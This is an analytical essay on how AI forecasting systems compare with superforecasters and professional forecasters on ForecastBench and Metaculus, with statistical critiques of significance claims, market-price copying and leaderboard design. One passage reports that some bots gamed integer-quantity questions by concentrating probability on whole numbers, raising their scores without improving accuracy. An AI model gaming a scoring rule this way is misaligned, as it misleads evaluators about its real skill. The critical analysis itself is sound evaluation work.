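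AI systems quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. On a leaderboard from 20 April 2026, reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the superforecasters scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's index and the leading AI system scored 67.9. That system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

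In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would occur by chance 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting than dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data.

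The company Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared improving AI systems with a fixed set of 2024 forecasts from people who worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it would lose business if customers decided that software was as good. But the institute makes part of the same criticism, warning that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Experiments in Tetlock's project also support the complaint about teamwork, although taking the median of many people's forecasts recovers some of the benefit of a team.

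Good Judgment's evidence that its own forecasters are better is weaker. It says they have consistently beaten the market on US interest rate decisions, and cites September 2025, when they gave a cut a 100 percent chance while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 93 percent, their Brier score was better by about 0.005. Good Judgment also chose this example after the decision.

The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026 that could settle much of the argument, but there was no sign of its results by early December. When Alexander surveyed the field on 19 November, he still relied on the July comparison for ForecastBench.

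### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professional forecasters had three days to answer each of 100 questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. The bots answered these questions and 227 others. Metaculus used only the 227 to choose the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with that of the professionals.

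This is a good way to deal with lucky winners, because luck on the qualifying questions doesn't help a bot in the comparison.

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If an event happens after the bots gave it 50 percent and the professionals gave it 60 percent, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

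| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about a quarter of one percent. The change since mid-2025 is much too large to be noise, so the bots have improved relative to professionals. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as saying that its professionals led "by a large margin", but that was before the spring results came out in September.

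These results are for the best bots. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, down from nine in spring.

Even a live contest can reward something other than foresight. Some bots exploited questions about quantities that had to be whole numbers, such as aircraft deliveries, by putting all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. People could hardly do the same because they had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

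Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the standings on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621 and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but he compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they show that bots are equal to people.

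If the top ten were equally skilled and half of them were bots, a bot would win half the time. The win is therefore good evidence that bots belong among the leading contestants, but weak evidence that the best forecaster is now a bot.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean a tie

The summer comparison between professionals and bots had a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5 percent chance that the teams are equally good.

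A high p-value can come from a small difference or from a test too small to detect a large one. In a tournament with five questions, for example, almost no one's score would differ significantly from a superforecaster's.

The summer interval of roughly −7 to 6 is calculated from the p-value. A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on each side of the gap. The professionals could therefore have a real lead of 6 points, or the bots a lead of 5. The spring score was further from zero but had a narrower interval, so spring is better evidence that the teams are close.

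To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an evaluator must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that every difference in the interval is smaller than that. If Metaculus had chosen 5 points, the bots would have barely passed in spring and failed in summer. Choosing 5 points now would prove nothing, because anyone can see from the table which limits the bots would pass.

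The same caution applies to Cassi's p-value of 0.41. ForecastBench's overall score gives equal weight to market and dataset questions, so the superforecasters' 57 market answers count as much as their 521 dataset answers. In April, the 95 percent interval for their market score ran from 76.3 to 85.8. With an interval that wide, an AI system could be several points worse without the difference being significant. The institute reasonably says its results fit parity better than AI superiority, but they also fit a modest human lead.

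### Copying the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. A program that repeated this price would add no new information, but it would have a Brier score of about 0.084. That score looks very good, partly because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) used 423,396 settled forecasts and the leaderboard as it stood in August to calculate the score that copying earns on the contest's own index.

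| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 percent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A program that copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models gained more than 16 points from seeing the price, but they would have scored even higher by repeating it unchanged. Cassi scored 76.6, almost 27 points more than a forecaster with no information would, but less than 6 points more than one that copied the price.

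Dominus tested 527 entrants separately against the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The second result is more striking. The first is weak evidence about the best current systems, because the entrants include many older and simpler models.

Two came close, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Without the correction, Cassi's system led the market by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters led it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This makes sense for the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen as its human standard in 2024, but less sense for Cassi's system, which drew attention by reaching the top of the leaderboard. Many of the same questions presumably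 helped it get there, so any luck it had on them had already helped it get noticed.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, also used ForecastBench data. It reports that leading models added almost no information beyond the market price across 25 rounds and had not improved as they grew larger, while the superforecasters added much more in their one round. The finding is about leading models in general, so a specialized system such as Cassi's could still do better.

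A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it, because good forecasters who read the same news should often agree, and a correlation can't show how a forecast was made. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the forecasts of today's leaders follow prices as closely. The superforecasters used prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36 percent seemed "about right".

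Using the market price is sensible for anyone who wants the most accurate number. It becomes a problem when a company presents the result as its system's own forecasting ability, especially to customers whose questions have no market. The baseline models' score of 51.5 without the price suggests that a system may forecast less accurately on such questions, although those models lack the search tools and other aids that specialized systems have.

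The mix of questions can affect a forecaster's score against the market. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better against the price when the market is uncertain. Adjusting for the superforecasters' mix changed their lead by only 0.0006, which suggests that the mix matters little in their case. Changes in the markets themselves are harder to adjust for. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, a lead of 0.017 may be harder to achieve now than it was for the superforecasters.

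### How many questions are enough

The estimate by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov that it takes about 350 questions to detect a lead of 0.02 over the market comes from some fairly simple algebra. Let b be the market price, p the system's forecast, and x the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The system's gain on one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only the last part depends on the outcome. If the event has a true probability q, the variance of the gain is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². A system that copies the price always has zero gain, so its results contain no information about its skill. A system that forecasts far from the price can show more skill, but its score also depends more on luck.

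Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events have a 50 percent chance and that the system typically differs from the price by 15 points. The gain on one question then has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the average over n questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, the true lead has to be about 2.49 standard errors. Setting the lead at 0.02 gives

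n = (2.49 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 350.

Detecting a lead of 0.05 would take 56 questions, but detecting a lead of 0.01 would take about 1,400. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov advise against using fewer than 140 questions to rank systems.

The figure of 350 is a planning estimate that depends heavily on its assumptions. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, less than half the assumed value. With that standard deviation, about 65 questions would be enough to detect a lead of 0.02. The superforecasters probably stayed closer to the price, and many of the questions had fairly predictable answers. However, all their forecasts came from a single day, and a surprise that affected several questions at once would make the real uncertainty larger than the interval indicates.

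Links between questions can make a test look much bigger than it is. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models predicted which live Kickstarter campaigns would raise the most money, and they were markedly more accurate than managers and investors. This was a fair live test with no market price for the models to copy. However, the 870 comparisons came from pairing just 30 projects with each other in both orders, so the test had only 30 outcomes. One unexpectedly popular project would affect 58 of the comparisons.

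### The choices that a tournament leaves open

An organizer who needs clear answers within a few months tends to ask about things that somebody already measures. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can do well on these using sports and climate databases. Good Judgment's customers ask about new political situations where data are scarce. It says AI hasn't matched its forecasters on those questions, though it admits its sample is small.

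Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Neither people nor AI systems have a good record of forecasting AI progress. Alexander gives the example of leading forecasters who, in summer 2026, gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics within the year. AI then solved one. A single surprise picked out afterwards is weak evidence, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that collected forecasts in advance, from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests in both years, even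 after machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Someone who relies on a superforecaster's overall record, or on an AI system's equally good one, could therefore be badly misled about AI progress.

The way a leaderboard presents scores can also mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the contest, and the newer ones were harder. Anyone who compared Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would conclude that the superforecasters were well ahead, when the August leaderboard had them one point behind. The lead over the market price is a safer figure to quote because it didn't change.

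Repeated entry is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because every individual result can be genuine. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected AI to pass the human score early because "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The human standard is a single entry, while AI developers get new attempts every two weeks. In July, one company, Torchcast, held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, though it may simply have had the best system.

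ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, which reduces the effect of early luck. It could reduce this effect further by adding a qualifying round like Metaculus's. Each developer would use past results to choose one entry, and ForecastBench would compare that entry with the superforecasters only on questions that opened after the choice was made.
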